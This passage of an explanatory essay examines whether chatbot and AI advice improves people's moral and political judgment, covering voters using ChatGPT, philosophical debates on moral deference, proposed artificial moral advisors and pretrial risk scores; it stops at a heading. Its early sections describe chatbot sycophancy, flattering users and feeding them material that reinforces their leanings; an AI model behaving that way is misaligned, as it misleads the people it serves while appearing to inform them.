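# Does AI Assistance Improve Human Moral and Political Judgment?

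## What it would mean for judgment to improve

AI cognitive assistance is information, argument, advice, scores or mediation that an AI system gives to a person who still makes the judgment. Most people encounter it through chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce language. Users ask chatbots whether they owe a friend an apology, which claims to believe and whom to vote for. The risk scores that some criminal courts give to judges also count, since the judge still decides. Philosophers, psychologists and political scientists have studied whether such assistance improves human judgment, but they have not all meant the same thing by "improves".

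Voting shows the difficulty. Californians had 14 propositions to research for the 2026 midterm elections. In Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio used three chatbots to research his own ballot. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

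Imagine a voter who asks a chatbot how to vote on a measure capping yearly rent increases at 3%. Twenty minutes later, she has learned that the cap exempts new buildings. She has also moved from leaning no to leaning yes, and she feels surer of her yes than she ever felt of her no. A questionnaire could measure these changes in knowledge, opinion and confidence separately, and any of them could have happened without the others. None of them shows that she is wiser about the measure. To be wiser, she would have to recognize what the choice depends on and give it the weight she would give it on reflection.

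NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his real ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. One Senate candidate had published little on immigration, and the chatbot did not assume she held her party's usual position. Johnson called ChatGPT a "people pleaser". It seemed to be informing him, but Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behavior, warned NPR that a chatbot might select material that pushes users further the way they already lean, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

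Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. People have a matching weakness, motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion they want to reach steers their thinking. The two could easily reinforce each other, because a user who hopes for a yes will often phrase the question to get one.

### The missing answer key

The rent measure raises both a factual question and a question of value. The factual question is whether caps of this sort reduce building. Economists may disagree about the answer, but evidence bears on it and some of them could turn out to be right. The question of value is whether a sitting tenant's security should count for more than a cheaper flat for someone who has not yet moved to the city, and no data will settle that. Ordinary words blur the distinction. A voter who calls the cap "unfair" is probably saying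 something about both its effects and what people deserve.

Many philosophers think value questions have right answers, but no list of answers is generally accepted, so an experimenter can't mark a participant's view on rent control the way a teacher marks arithmetic. Checking an adviser's track record on moral questions runs into the same problem. It seems one must already be able to recognize the right answers to do it, and then one hardly needs the adviser. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, discusses this worry and thinks a person can get round it by checking the adviser in an area where her own judgment is good, then relying on the adviser outside that area. That seems reasonable for a wise friend. It may be less reasonable for an LLM, because one that answers one sort of question well may not answer another sort well.

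Without an answer key to score judgments against, researchers use substitute measures. The six below cover most of what they measure, and each rests on an assumption that a critic could reject.

### Six yardsticks

Accuracy is how often a person's factual beliefs or predictions are correct. Researchers measure it with quiz questions or by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. It is appealing because it requires almost no moral theory, only the premise that people judge better when they have their facts right. But a voter could get full marks on a quiz about a ballot measure on rent after reading only true statements that favor one side, or by copying the chatbot's answers. A prediction score may also depend on a value judgment, because someone had to choose which outcome to predict and how many false alarms to accept for each miss.

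Coherence is the fit between a judgment and the person's own considered values and other judgments. Its best-known form is the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. She looks for principles that would account for them, then adjusts principles and judgments until they agree. In the demanding "wide" version, she also tests both against rival principles and arguments, and everything is open to revision. A researcher can apply a modest part of this method by asking whether a chatbot brought someone's vote closer to priorities she had stated beforehand, without judging the priorities themselves.

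A person can be coherent and still wrong. Critics of Rawls's method object that its result may be no more than coherent fiction, and that someone who starts from a fixed conviction that random killing is a duty could reach equilibrium with the conviction intact. Defenders reply that the wide search for counter-arguments justifies the result, so the objection applies mostly to the narrow version, in which people make the opinions they already hold consistent. An AI assistant could greatly widen that search, but it could also raise a user's coherence score, with much less effort on her part, by learning her opinions and leaving out whatever conflicts with them.

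Judgment can also be measured by responsiveness to reasons, which is whether good reasons shift people more than bad reasons or none do, whatever conclusion they reach. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this by giving participants a chatbot's recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons attached. The measure assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on which reasons for it are good. This is plausible when the reasons are very good or very bad, but doubtful for those in between. Absurd reasons make for a clean experiment, but they are easy to reject, and the arguments that mislead people tend to be fluent. A participant may also be unmoved by a good argument because they have heard it before and have an answer to it.

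Impartiality is whether people judge their own case, or their own side, as they would judge anyone else's. One test is whether they judge the same conduct differently when it is attributed to an ally rather than an opponent. Motivated reasoning distorts judgment most visibly here, and knowing about it does little to correct it. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes Susan, whose friends play pranks on a new girl and insist that they are only teasing. Susan suspects that she is going easy on them, but she can't tell by how much, and if she tries to correct for it she may overreact to harmless jokes. Using impartiality as a standard rests on the moral assumption that a judge's relation to the people involved should make no difference. Many would say that parents may put their own children first, and on that view some partiality is not a mistake. The standard also fails to detect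 unfairness that a person applies equally to everyone.

The deliberative standard compares a change of view with what happens when citizens hear balanced information and discuss it with people who disagree. The benchmark is the deliberative poll, in which researchers question a representative sample before and after briefings, small-group discussion and a session with experts. One reason to count a similar change in a chatbot's favor is that discussion at least exposes a voter to the objections of neighbors who start from different judgments. A voter who has worked out a coherent view alone has perhaps justified it to herself, but not to them. The standard assumes that opinions after a fair process deserve more weight than opinions before it, and somebody must decide which briefing is balanced. Very different processes can also produce similar results, since a one-sided sales pitch might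 move a group to the same average position as a weekend of discussion.

Retained skill is how well a person judges once the tool is gone. Measuring it requires one of the other yardsticks to score the person's judgments, plus the assumption that being able to judge for oneself matters. Few people would insist on that ability for finding a restaurant, but Landes and colleagues take it seriously for morality. They count deskilling, the loss of competence through reliance on a tool, among the dangers of AI advice. A fair test needs new cases, since a participant who remembers the chatbot's verdicts on the old ones will look skilled without being so. Testing also has to continue over time, because a test on the same afternoon can't detect a decline that takes years.

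### Why deferring about morality seems worse than deferring about physics

A person could do well on accuracy, and even on impartiality, by believing whatever a good adviser says. Philosophers use the term moral deference for adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is right. People accept deference in science. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter, which we believe because the physicist seems to know. Howell, writing ten years before ChatGPT, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions as Google Maps gives directions. Although relying on the map seems sensible, relying on the moral app seems off to many people, Howell included, even on the assumption that it is reliable.

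Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks what could be wrong with accepting moral knowledge from a trustworthy friend, if such knowledge exists and can be passed on. Hills grants that some of the unease comes from the difficulty of identifying moral experts when people disagree so much. But that disagreement should shake people's confidence in their own moral judgment just as much, so it cannot explain why they think it important to make up their own minds.

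Hills argues that deference may transmit knowledge but usually does not transmit understanding. To understand why eating meat is wrong, if it is, a person must grasp the reason, which Hills describes as having a set of abilities. The person can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and identify the reason for the conclusion, and she can do both in a similar but not identical case. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim. Hills connects these abilities with acting well. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, perhaps with good motives, but not for the reasons that make it right.

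Howell accepts much of this but thinks it misses something. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions and gets all his basic judgments from the app. Urkel can explain and justify endlessly, but he still seems deficient. Ursula is bad at explanations, but there is something admirable in how reliably she does the right thing and feels appropriately about it. Howell concludes that Urkel's fault is one of character. A virtue such as generosity connects belief, feeling, motive and action, and a belief that someone has merely looked up may lack those connections. Hills doubts that this problem is unique to deference. A flash of intuition can be just as isolated from the rest of a person's outlook, and a true belief taken on trust might be the first step towards an integrated one.

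Howell also distinguishes kinds of deference that people tend to confuse, and his distinctions apply well to chatbots. When Johnson took ChatGPT's word for a senator's record on border funding, he deferred about facts, which Howell finds unproblematic. Johnson also outlined his political beliefs to the chatbot and tried to work out which candidates best represented his values. As far as he took its word on that, he was using it as a sort of moral calculator. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it somewhat troubling, more so when the user cannot see how the chatbot reached its answer. He is most troubled by foundational deference, in which a person adopts a value that does not derive from any she already had.

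Defenders of deference start from ordinary life. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They have an interest in the answer, so they ask a friend who has none, and it is hard to see anything wrong with that. Other people may also be better at spotting unfairness or a racist remark because they have had more practice. Sliwa compares this with reading X-rays, where a beginner does well to ask a supervisor about the difficult ones and gets better by doing so. If that is right, deference can build the skill that its critics expect it to erode. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch goes further and argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, which sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from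 Wrong*, Sliwa disputes Hills's account of moral understanding. Sliwa takes it to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks that Hills's stress on explanation leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hills says that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable, and Howell allows that someone who would otherwise act wrongly should often defer. They still disagree about how much is lost by deferring. Much also depends on the adviser, and Sliwa's argument gives only limited support for relying on chatbots. The couple in her example do well to ask a friend because the friend does not share their interest in the answer, whereas a sycophantic chatbot in effect adopts that interest. She also thinks that deferring on a controversial question, such as whether eating meat is wrong, goes badly because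 of the controversy; most ballot measures are controversial too.

### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants either to use a chatbot or to join a control group that does not. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so if their later answers differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot is the likely cause. If the control group did nothing, though, the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot helps voters more than the official voter guide does, because that requires a comparison with people who read the guide.

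Careful researchers also preregister their studies by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Without preregistration, they can try many comparisons and report the ones that worked, often in good faith. If they run 20 independent comparisons where no effect exists, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Landes and colleagues state that they did not preregister the first of their three studies, but they posted the data and analysis code, so others can at least try different analyses.

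Because studies use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary. Suppose 1,000 voters discuss the rent cap with a chatbot, 1,000 do not, and all rate their support from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the chatbot group 55, with an SD of 25 in each. The effect is (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2 SD. A rise of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 would also be 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average voter in the chatbot group now supports the cap more than about 58% of the control group does, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The margin of error on the five-point difference is roughly two points either way. With only 100 voters in each group, it would be about seven points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

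An effect measured in SDs depends on the spread of voters' views as well as the size of the shift. A five-point shift is 0.2 SD when the SD is 25, but 0.5 SD when voters nearly agree to begin with and the SD is 10. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one voter in ten moved by 50 points and the rest stayed where they were. The effect would also be 0.2 SD whether the voters had learned something true about the cap or had merely enjoyed the flattery.

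## Proposals for an artificial moral advisor

The idea of an artificial moral advisor, an AI system designed to improve a person's moral judgments or conduct, grew out of a dispute about using drugs for the same purpose. In *Unfit for the Future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) argued that human moral psychology has not kept up with human power. Philosophy Now's *Moral Enhancement* gives a short version of their argument. People can harm each other more easily than they can help, and science has made the imbalance worse. Moral feeling developed in groups about the size of a small village, and it now has to cope with climate change and with weapons that could end all higher life on the planet. Savulescu and Persson concluded that people urgently need stronger moral motives, and they were prepared to produce them by biological means, an approach known as moral bioenhancement. Its supporters have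 mentioned serotonin as a way to moderate aggression and the heart drug propranolol as a way to reduce racial bias.

Harris, in *Moral enhancement and freedom*, replied that the only reliable methods are very old ones, such as education and socialization. Harris also objected that a treatment that prevented people from doing wrong would take away their "freedom to fall", a phrase borrowed from Milton. Savulescu and Persson answered with a thought experiment, which Lara (2021) recounts in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. A computer called the God Machine intervenes only when people are about to cause great harm or injustice. People have fewer options, but Savulescu and Persson think they still act freely, just as a person too honest to consider lying is no less free than a liar. The comparison is not quite fair, because the honest person's honesty is her own, while the machine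 interferes from outside. Lara grants that having fewer options need not make people less free, but objects that the drugs change a person's motives without going through her reasoning. A drug that reduces aggression might also reduce the anger that a grave injustice deserves.

Unlike a biomedical intervention, an app does not alter the brain, and its user can ignore it. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, argued that AI could also answer critics who thought moral enhancement was doomed because people cannot agree on a single account of right action. They said this disagreement is a problem for some biomedical interventions, but an AI tailored to each user's values would preserve the diversity of moral views. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes an assistant that would warn a user who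 was too tired or stressed to decide well, track her moral goals, and ask her questions, such as whether she expected to feel shame afterwards. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, had already judged such functions too weak to guide anyone's behavior and proposed a machine that would offer arguments from Kantian or utilitarian theory. Later designs divide similarly into those that apply the user's values and those that argue with her about them.

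### An advisor that applies the user's principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with cases in which people apply their own principles poorly, though the principles may be sound. A shopper who cares about hens buys the wrong eggs because she has no time to research them. Racial bias distorts the judgments of people committed to equality. Governments imposed military quarantines during outbreaks of plague in the 1990s, but not for tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death.

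Their advisor would work much like an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby. The user first supplies her principles. She can state them herself or answer questions about particular cases, from which the system infers her rules. She can also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts have prepared for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires. The system then gathers the facts relevant to her principles, works out how well each option satisfies them, and recommends the best one. It could also rank the others. For a strict utilitarian it would consider only expected utility, and for other users it would weigh utility against whatever else they care about. The user decides whether to follow the advice.

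Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". In Firth's theory of what moral statements mean, calling an act right roughly means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The observer knows all non-ethical facts and can keep them in mind at once. It is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise resembles an average person. One old complaint was that no human being fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think a machine could come closer.

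Their advisor differs from Firth's model in which facts it considers. Firth gave his observer all the facts, because a rule about which ones matter morally would have assumed part of what he was trying to define. A working system needs such a rule, and Giubilini and Savulescu base it on the user's principles. For a user who cares about animals, the system looks up farming methods, and for one who cares about fair wages, it looks up what the restaurant pays its staff. The advice is therefore relative to the user, since every recommendation implicitly has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant." Giubilini and Savulescu call the advisor only "quasi-relativistic", apparently because it would also have "moral filters" that rule out some principles regardless of who holds them. They do not believe relativism is true, and they describe the relativist advisor as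 a practical first step away from it.

The advisor also has two other features of the ideal observer, in modified form. It is disinterested unless the user tells it to favor someone, and it is consistent in that the same principles and facts always produce the same advice. A chatbot that changed its advice when the user reworded the question would fail this test of consistency.

Critics objected that Firth left out emotion, which the advisor also lacks. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions are mostly shortcuts for calculation and alarms that draw attention to what matters, and that software could eventually do both jobs better. They concede that software cannot supply the approval that makes a person endorse a judgment. Emotions also motivate people to act on their judgments. To help with this emotional side of judgment, Giubilini and Savulescu would add technology that warns people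 when their emotional state may distort a decision. If it proves effective, they would also add neurofeedback training, in which people see readings of their own brain activity and learn to alter it, including in areas related to empathy.

### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, make two complaints about advisors of this kind. First, once the user has entered her values, she has little to do and doesn't need to understand how they lead to the recommendation, so she might decide no better than before if the machine stopped working. Second, the machine doesn't encourage her to question the values themselves. People are reluctant to change their values anyway, and Lara and Deckers expect them to be more reluctant when a reliable machine seems to support the result. They note that Savulescu and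 Maslen had already admitted that such a system might encourage deference instead of deeper reflection.

Lara and Deckers reject even more firmly any system that would make moral decisions for people. In their example, Geoff, who grew up eating mussels, finds animals on an island that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. He is about to boil them when they speak to him, which might move him to stop. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer could rely only on parameters fixed in advance, so it would go on treating the animals as mussels. This part of the argument is outdated, since a present-day LLM would easily recognize the animals' speech as a reason to reconsider. But they also hold that moral judgment requires emotional sensitivity, an objection that better language skills do not resolve.

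In Lara and Deckers's own design, the user always begins by proposing a solution, and she makes the final decision. In between, the assistant questions her. Many of the sample questions are very simple, such as "Why? And why? What makes you think that?" The assistant checks her factual claims against the evidence and points out ambiguous words, fallacies and contradictions. It tells her what the main ethical theories imply and what people commonly think, and warns her if hunger or lack of sleep may be affecting her. Once she has decided, it advises her on how to carry out her decision. The assistant starts with no list of values and gives no moral verdict.

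In a later paper, Lara names the assistant SocrAI and argues that it would increase autonomy, meaning that people act on values they have examined and made their own. Lara also argues that it would have more information and patience than a human teacher and be available at any hour. In 2021, Lara thought human teachers were still better at conversation, because virtual assistants were slow and missed nuances, but hoped that systems such as GPT-3, an early LLM, would help. LLMs have since largely solved these problems.

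A harder problem for Lara's assistant is that people may not enjoy using it. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates's partners often become tense and hostile. Lara prefers the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas, and expects users to be more cooperative with an assistant that doesn't push a doctrine. But Lara admits that it will attract only people who already think an unexamined life is not worth living. Making the assistant more agreeable would be easy, and in 2019 Lara and Deckers suggested that users would trust software more if its personality resembled their own. By 2021 Lara had turned against such techniques because they could make users dependent or easy to manipulate.

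### The cup, twice

In Giubilini and Savulescu's first example, a woman wants to recycle an empty cup because she cares about the environment, but she doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. She has already entered her commitment to the environment into their proposed advisor. Suppose the system identifies the cup as cardboard with a plastic lining, finds that the plant serving the nearest bin can't process it, and within a few seconds directs her to a bin across the road. Judged by coherence, this is a clear gain, because her action now fits her values. She has deferred to the system only about facts, and even critics of moral deference accept that.

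Lara and Deckers's list of functions shows roughly how a conversation about the cup would go, though the example is not theirs. She proposes the paper bin. The assistant asks why, and she says that recycling is good for the environment. It asks whether by "good" she means less landfill or lower emissions, and tells her that the evidence doesn't support her belief about paper bins. It might also ask how her concern about waste fits with buying a disposable cup every morning. She still decides to recycle this one, and the assistant directs her to the bin across the road, since it is allowed to advise on carrying out decisions.

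So the two designs can end with the same instruction. The Socratic route seems far too long for a decision about a cup, but it is more likely to get her to reconsider her morning habit, which probably matters more than which bin she uses. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor could also raise the habit, since they allow it to suggest alternative actions and values, but its basic operation doesn't require it to.

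The example is also an easy one for their advisor, because nearly all the difficulty is factual. In a better test from O'Neill and colleagues, Flora is worried about eating meat and visits her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked a chicken. An advisor would need to know how much weight Flora gives to her grandmother's feelings compared with the welfare of chickens. Flora may never have thought about this, and may find out only at the table. O'Neill and colleagues suppose that eating the chicken is the best choice by Flora's own values. If she eats it merely because the system recommended it, without recognizing that eating it would show appreciation, they think her action might not count as a moral one. She would also be no better prepared to make a similar choice next time.

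### Users with bad values

An advisor that helps its user act on her values will do so just as efficiently when those values are bad. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish helping someone act on her own core values from making her morally better. Doing the first also achieves the second if her values are roughly right. If they are badly wrong, an advisor that makes her more consistent could make her behavior worse.

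Giubilini and Savulescu have two replies. The first is the filters, which a panel of moral experts would help to set. The advisor would, for example, never recommend killing or stealing. They accept that killing is occasionally justified, but think such cases are rare enough for the advisor to be useful without covering them. Such filters would probably stop the advisor from helping a would-be murderer, but it would still help a shopper who wants the cheapest eggs and thinks the suffering of hens doesn't matter at all, because her view is legal and common. A stricter filter could exclude her view, but then the advisor would be imposing a contested view, which tailoring it to the user was supposed to avoid.

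The second reply is that surprising advice can lead people to revise their principles. Suppose a user chooses utilitarianism and the advisor tells her to give half her income to charity. She might conclude that she should give a third, or she might decide that a theory that demands so much can't be right. Either way, the advisor has pushed her towards Rawls's reflective equilibrium. This is a good answer to the complaint that the advisor never challenges anyone, but it works only when the advice conflicts with something else the user believes. A recommendation to buy cheap eggs wouldn't surprise the shopper who doesn't care about hens, so it wouldn't lead to any revision.

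The Socratic assistant at least asks her why hens don't matter. Lara expects many bad positions to fail its demands for consistency, clear concepts and factual support. Some certainly would, since prejudice often rests on false beliefs. But a well-informed and consistent egoist could pass. Lara and Deckers themselves say that logic can't settle whether to follow the logical conclusions of egoism.

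Lara's further remedy is virtual reality, in which users would experience a situation from someone else's position. This is meant to convey what the other person thinks and feels without making the user want to help, so that the assistant remains neutral. Yet Lara also says that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration, a requirement that egoists reject. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to respond when a user defends one judgment by appeal to everyone's happiness and another by appeal to respect for persons, by asking for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. Philosophers who believe in several basic duties, with no master rule above them, would say that no such criterion exists, so an assistant that keeps asking for one takes a side in a long-standing dispute.

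O'Neill and colleagues doubt that any such system could be neutral. Designers choose which options appear and in what order, and users can't inspect most of those choices, so a user may be unable to tell whether an advisor serves her values or somebody else's. O'Neill and colleagues also worry about the record a personalized advisor would have to keep of its user's values. A landlord might want to know which applicants have little regard for property rights, and a government might want to know much more about people's values.

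### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral skill depends on repeated practice, and that people who hand moral work over to technology may lose that skill, which she called moral deskilling. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply the argument to AI advisors. They argue that even someone who follows a fixed moral theory has to notice what matters in a given situation, and that ready-made recommendations give her less practice at this. They compare this with satellite navigation, citing research that links habitual use to worse spatial memory. Many people would accept that loss, because map-reading is only a means of getting somewhere. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think moral skill is valuable in itself, so no other skill gained in exchange could make up for losing it.

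Critics of AI advisors sometimes conflate the prediction that a user who loses her advisor will judge no better than she did before she had it with the prediction that she will judge worse. The first is plausible for any system that gives recommendations without reasons. The analogy with navigation apps supports the second only weakly. A driver with a navigation app may never read a map again, but a person who asks a moral advisor which eggs to buy still practices moral judgment when she argues with her sister, brings up her children and has to be polite to colleagues she dislikes. The worry about decline is more serious for a general-purpose chatbot that people also consult about their families and colleagues.

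Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, answer the related charge that relying on advice will turn people into "moral cripples". They call this an empirical claim without data behind it, and add that people might learn from following an expert. They are right that the claim needs evidence, but wrong to say that this makes it easy to dismiss, since their own suggestion about learning needs evidence too. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention research on professional Go players, who played better after studying how AI systems play. This is encouraging for Rodríguez-López and Rueda's suggestion, because the Go systems were not built to teach. But people who try out a new moral idea usually don't get the kind of clear result that Go players get at the end of every game.

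### Authority and inspiration

People can receive a recommendation from an AI advisor without deferring to it, and they can also defer to an advisor that asks questions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai explain the difference between deferring and judging for oneself with the example of two friends, Sonja and Rahij, who are considering a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. She ends up with the same belief either way, but in the first case it depends on Rahij's reliability and in the second on her own eyesight. An "authority machine" is an AI advisor designed to work in the first way, and an "inspiration machine" is one designed to work in the second. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai put Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor in the first group, at least when it gives no reasons, and consider the Socratic assistant the best candidate for the second.

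One advantage of inspiration is that the source doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke prompts her to recheck her draft, and she finds a real mistake. In the same way, an LLM could prompt a user to see something true even if nobody knows how trustworthy it is on moral questions. This seems right, but an unreliable prompter will also waste people's time and may talk them out of sound views. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai partly allow for this by saying that an inspiration machine needs some legitimacy. Sonja has more reason to recheck her work if a colleague trained in statistics questions it.

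They also point out that the user's attitude matters more than whether the advice is worded as a question or an assertion. Most diners would take "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" as a verdict. But an assertion that steak is the right choice because it gives the most pleasure could prompt a diner to think if she treats it as a claim to examine. A designer can influence the user's attitude but not control it.

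This creates a difficulty for the Socratic assistant, because several of Lara and Deckers's sample questions are really statements. The assistant may ask a user whether she knows that her assertion has no scientific basis, or that her value is not a common one. She will probably take the first claim on trust, and the second encourages her to conform. Lara would let users stop the conversation and ask where the data came from. That helps with facts, but not with the assistant's choice of which beliefs to question. Lara and Deckers also expect people to find the machine more persuasive than a human adviser, because they will think it more reliable. They present this as an advantage, which is strange because the design is meant to make users think for themselves.

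People can also understand why they should do something without being motivated to do it. A diner may understand why she shouldn't order the steak and still order it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai hold that moral enhancement must improve people's motivation to act morally, and they believe that inspiration does this, but their argument shows at most that inspiration can give people better reasons. Lara acknowledges the problem and relies on reason to persuade people, adding that a conclusion will motivate them more if they have worked for it. That may well be true of some people. But Howell's Urkel, who can justify moral claims endlessly but lacks moral feeling, would do very well in a conversation with SocrAI, so doing well in one doesn't show that a person is motivated to act morally.

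### Can an AI be a moral expert?

Giubilini and Savulescu say that their advisor would be a better-informed expert than any human people trust. They take the idea of a moral expert from Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that someone with the relevant facts, skill in argument and time to think is more likely to reach a sound moral conclusion, and that moral philosophers often have these advantages.

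Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend the existence of moral experts against several objections. One is that ethics has no objective truths for an expert to know. They reply that people recognize better and worse film critics, and that expertise in economics also involves value judgments. They acknowledge that moral philosophers disagree, but say that philosophers often reach the same conclusion from different theories, and that people who get conflicting medical opinions consult another doctor. They also argue that taking advice does not destroy autonomy, since a person can choose her adviser and think about the reasons she receives.

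These replies make the idea of human moral expertise defensible. Extending it to AI depends on a generous definition of a moral expert as someone who either knows what people ought to do or can help them see more clearly what they have good reason to do. SocrAI would meet the second condition. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that it doesn't matter whether SocrAI really understands anything, so long as it points out real ambiguities and mistakes in reasoning. They think the question of deferring to it does not arise, because it never tells users what to do.

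That is a plausible case for AI as a skilled helper with moral reasoning, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that an AI's verdicts deserve trust. Rodríguez-López and Rueda themselves cite the philosopher Julia Driver's distinction between people who judge well, people who act well and people who are good at moral analysis. An LLM might excel at analysis without being a good judge. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest identifying good judges by how often they are right or by how well their followers' lives go, but both tests require an agreed set of correct answers, which we don't have. O'Neill and colleagues add that deferring to people may be acceptable partly because people can be held responsible for what they say, and an AI perhaps cannot. An AI's stated reasons may also not reflect the computation that produced its advice.

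### What an experiment could test

Giubilini and Savulescu's design implies that people will act more consistently with their own principles while using the advisor. Researchers could test this by asking shoppers to rank their priorities, randomly giving some the advisor and the rest an ordinary guide to food labels, and comparing how well each group's purchases match their priorities. A closer match among those with the advisor would count in its favor even if they learned nothing. The design also implies that surprising advice will lead some users to revise their principles, whereas Lara and Deckers would expect most to accept or ignore the advice without revising their principles.

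The Socratic assistant might do worse on that first test, because it is slow and some users would give up. If it delivers its promised benefit, its former users should notice more of the relevant considerations and contradict themselves less often than former users of the advisor when both groups judge new cases without AI. Researchers should also include a group who answer the same questions on paper, since the questions alone might produce any benefit. If the assistant is as neutral as Lara intends, people who start from opposite views should not all move towards the same conclusion, unless new facts explain the change.

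To test for deskilling, the researchers would also need a group with no tool, and would have to follow everyone for months. Advisor users would have to score below that group on unaided judgments at the end to show that the advisor had eroded their skill. An equal score would mean only that they had failed to learn.

The distinction between authority and inspiration suggests another experiment. Researchers could give participants the same moral argument, either as a verdict or as something to think over, and tell them a week later that the source was unreliable. Those who had deferred to the source should lose confidence in the conclusion, while those who had seen the reason for themselves should mostly remain confident. Some people will keep a view out of stubbornness, so the researchers would also have to ask participants to give the reason and apply it to a new case.

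## Risk scores given to judges in criminal courts

For more than twenty years, some criminal courts have given judges a simple form of AI advice called a risk score. This number, based mostly on a defendant's record, indicates how likely she is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges see it when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail and, in some states, when sentencing. The software is a decision-support tool, meaning that it provides a score or recommendation and the judge makes the decision. Risk scores are much narrower in scope than the moral advisors philosophers have proposed, but researchers have tested them on thousands of real cases.

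In May 2018 Brian Asmus, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, had to decide whether to require cash bail from a man with three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a physical fight with his fiancée. The man had already missed a court date. Asmus heard the lawyers argue, called it "a close call" and followed the risk score's recommendation (Associated Press, 2019). He released the man on a signature bond, which requires a signed promise but no deposit. According to PBS Wisconsin, the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but he broke his promise that October.

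### From a prediction to a recommendation

Asmus was using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA adds up points for nine risk factors, as Albright explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). Its developers derived the points from a dataset of 750,000 observations. Age is the only demographic factor, so race and gender don't enter the calculation. The tool produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these into a recommendation.

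Recommending whether to jail a defendant requires a value judgment that predicting her behavior does not. Suppose she has a 30% chance of committing a crime if released. Let p be this probability, and let ℓ be how bad it is to jail someone who would not have committed a crime, relative to releasing someone who does. Releasing her has an expected harm of p and jailing her has an expected harm of (1 − p) × ℓ, so jailing is better only if p is greater than ℓ / (1 + ℓ). A judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would jail her only if the risk were above 50%. The threshold is 75% for a judge who thinks needless jailing is three times as bad, and 20% for one who thinks it is a quarter as bad. If all three accept the 30% estimate, the first two would release her and the third would jail her.

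Somebody has to choose a value of ℓ, openly or not, before software can recommend anything. Albright calls recommendations the result of a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. The formula used in Dane County reflected community values as well as state law and local resources, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

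Sentencing is harder still, because judges also consider what an offender deserves. Young people are more likely to reoffend but also less culpable. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports that COMPAS, a widely discussed tool, gives 18-year-olds violence scores twice as high, on average, as those of 40-year-olds. A judge who sentences a high-scoring teenager leniently may have misjudged the risk, or judged it correctly and decided that something else mattered more.

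### Outcomes that nobody observes

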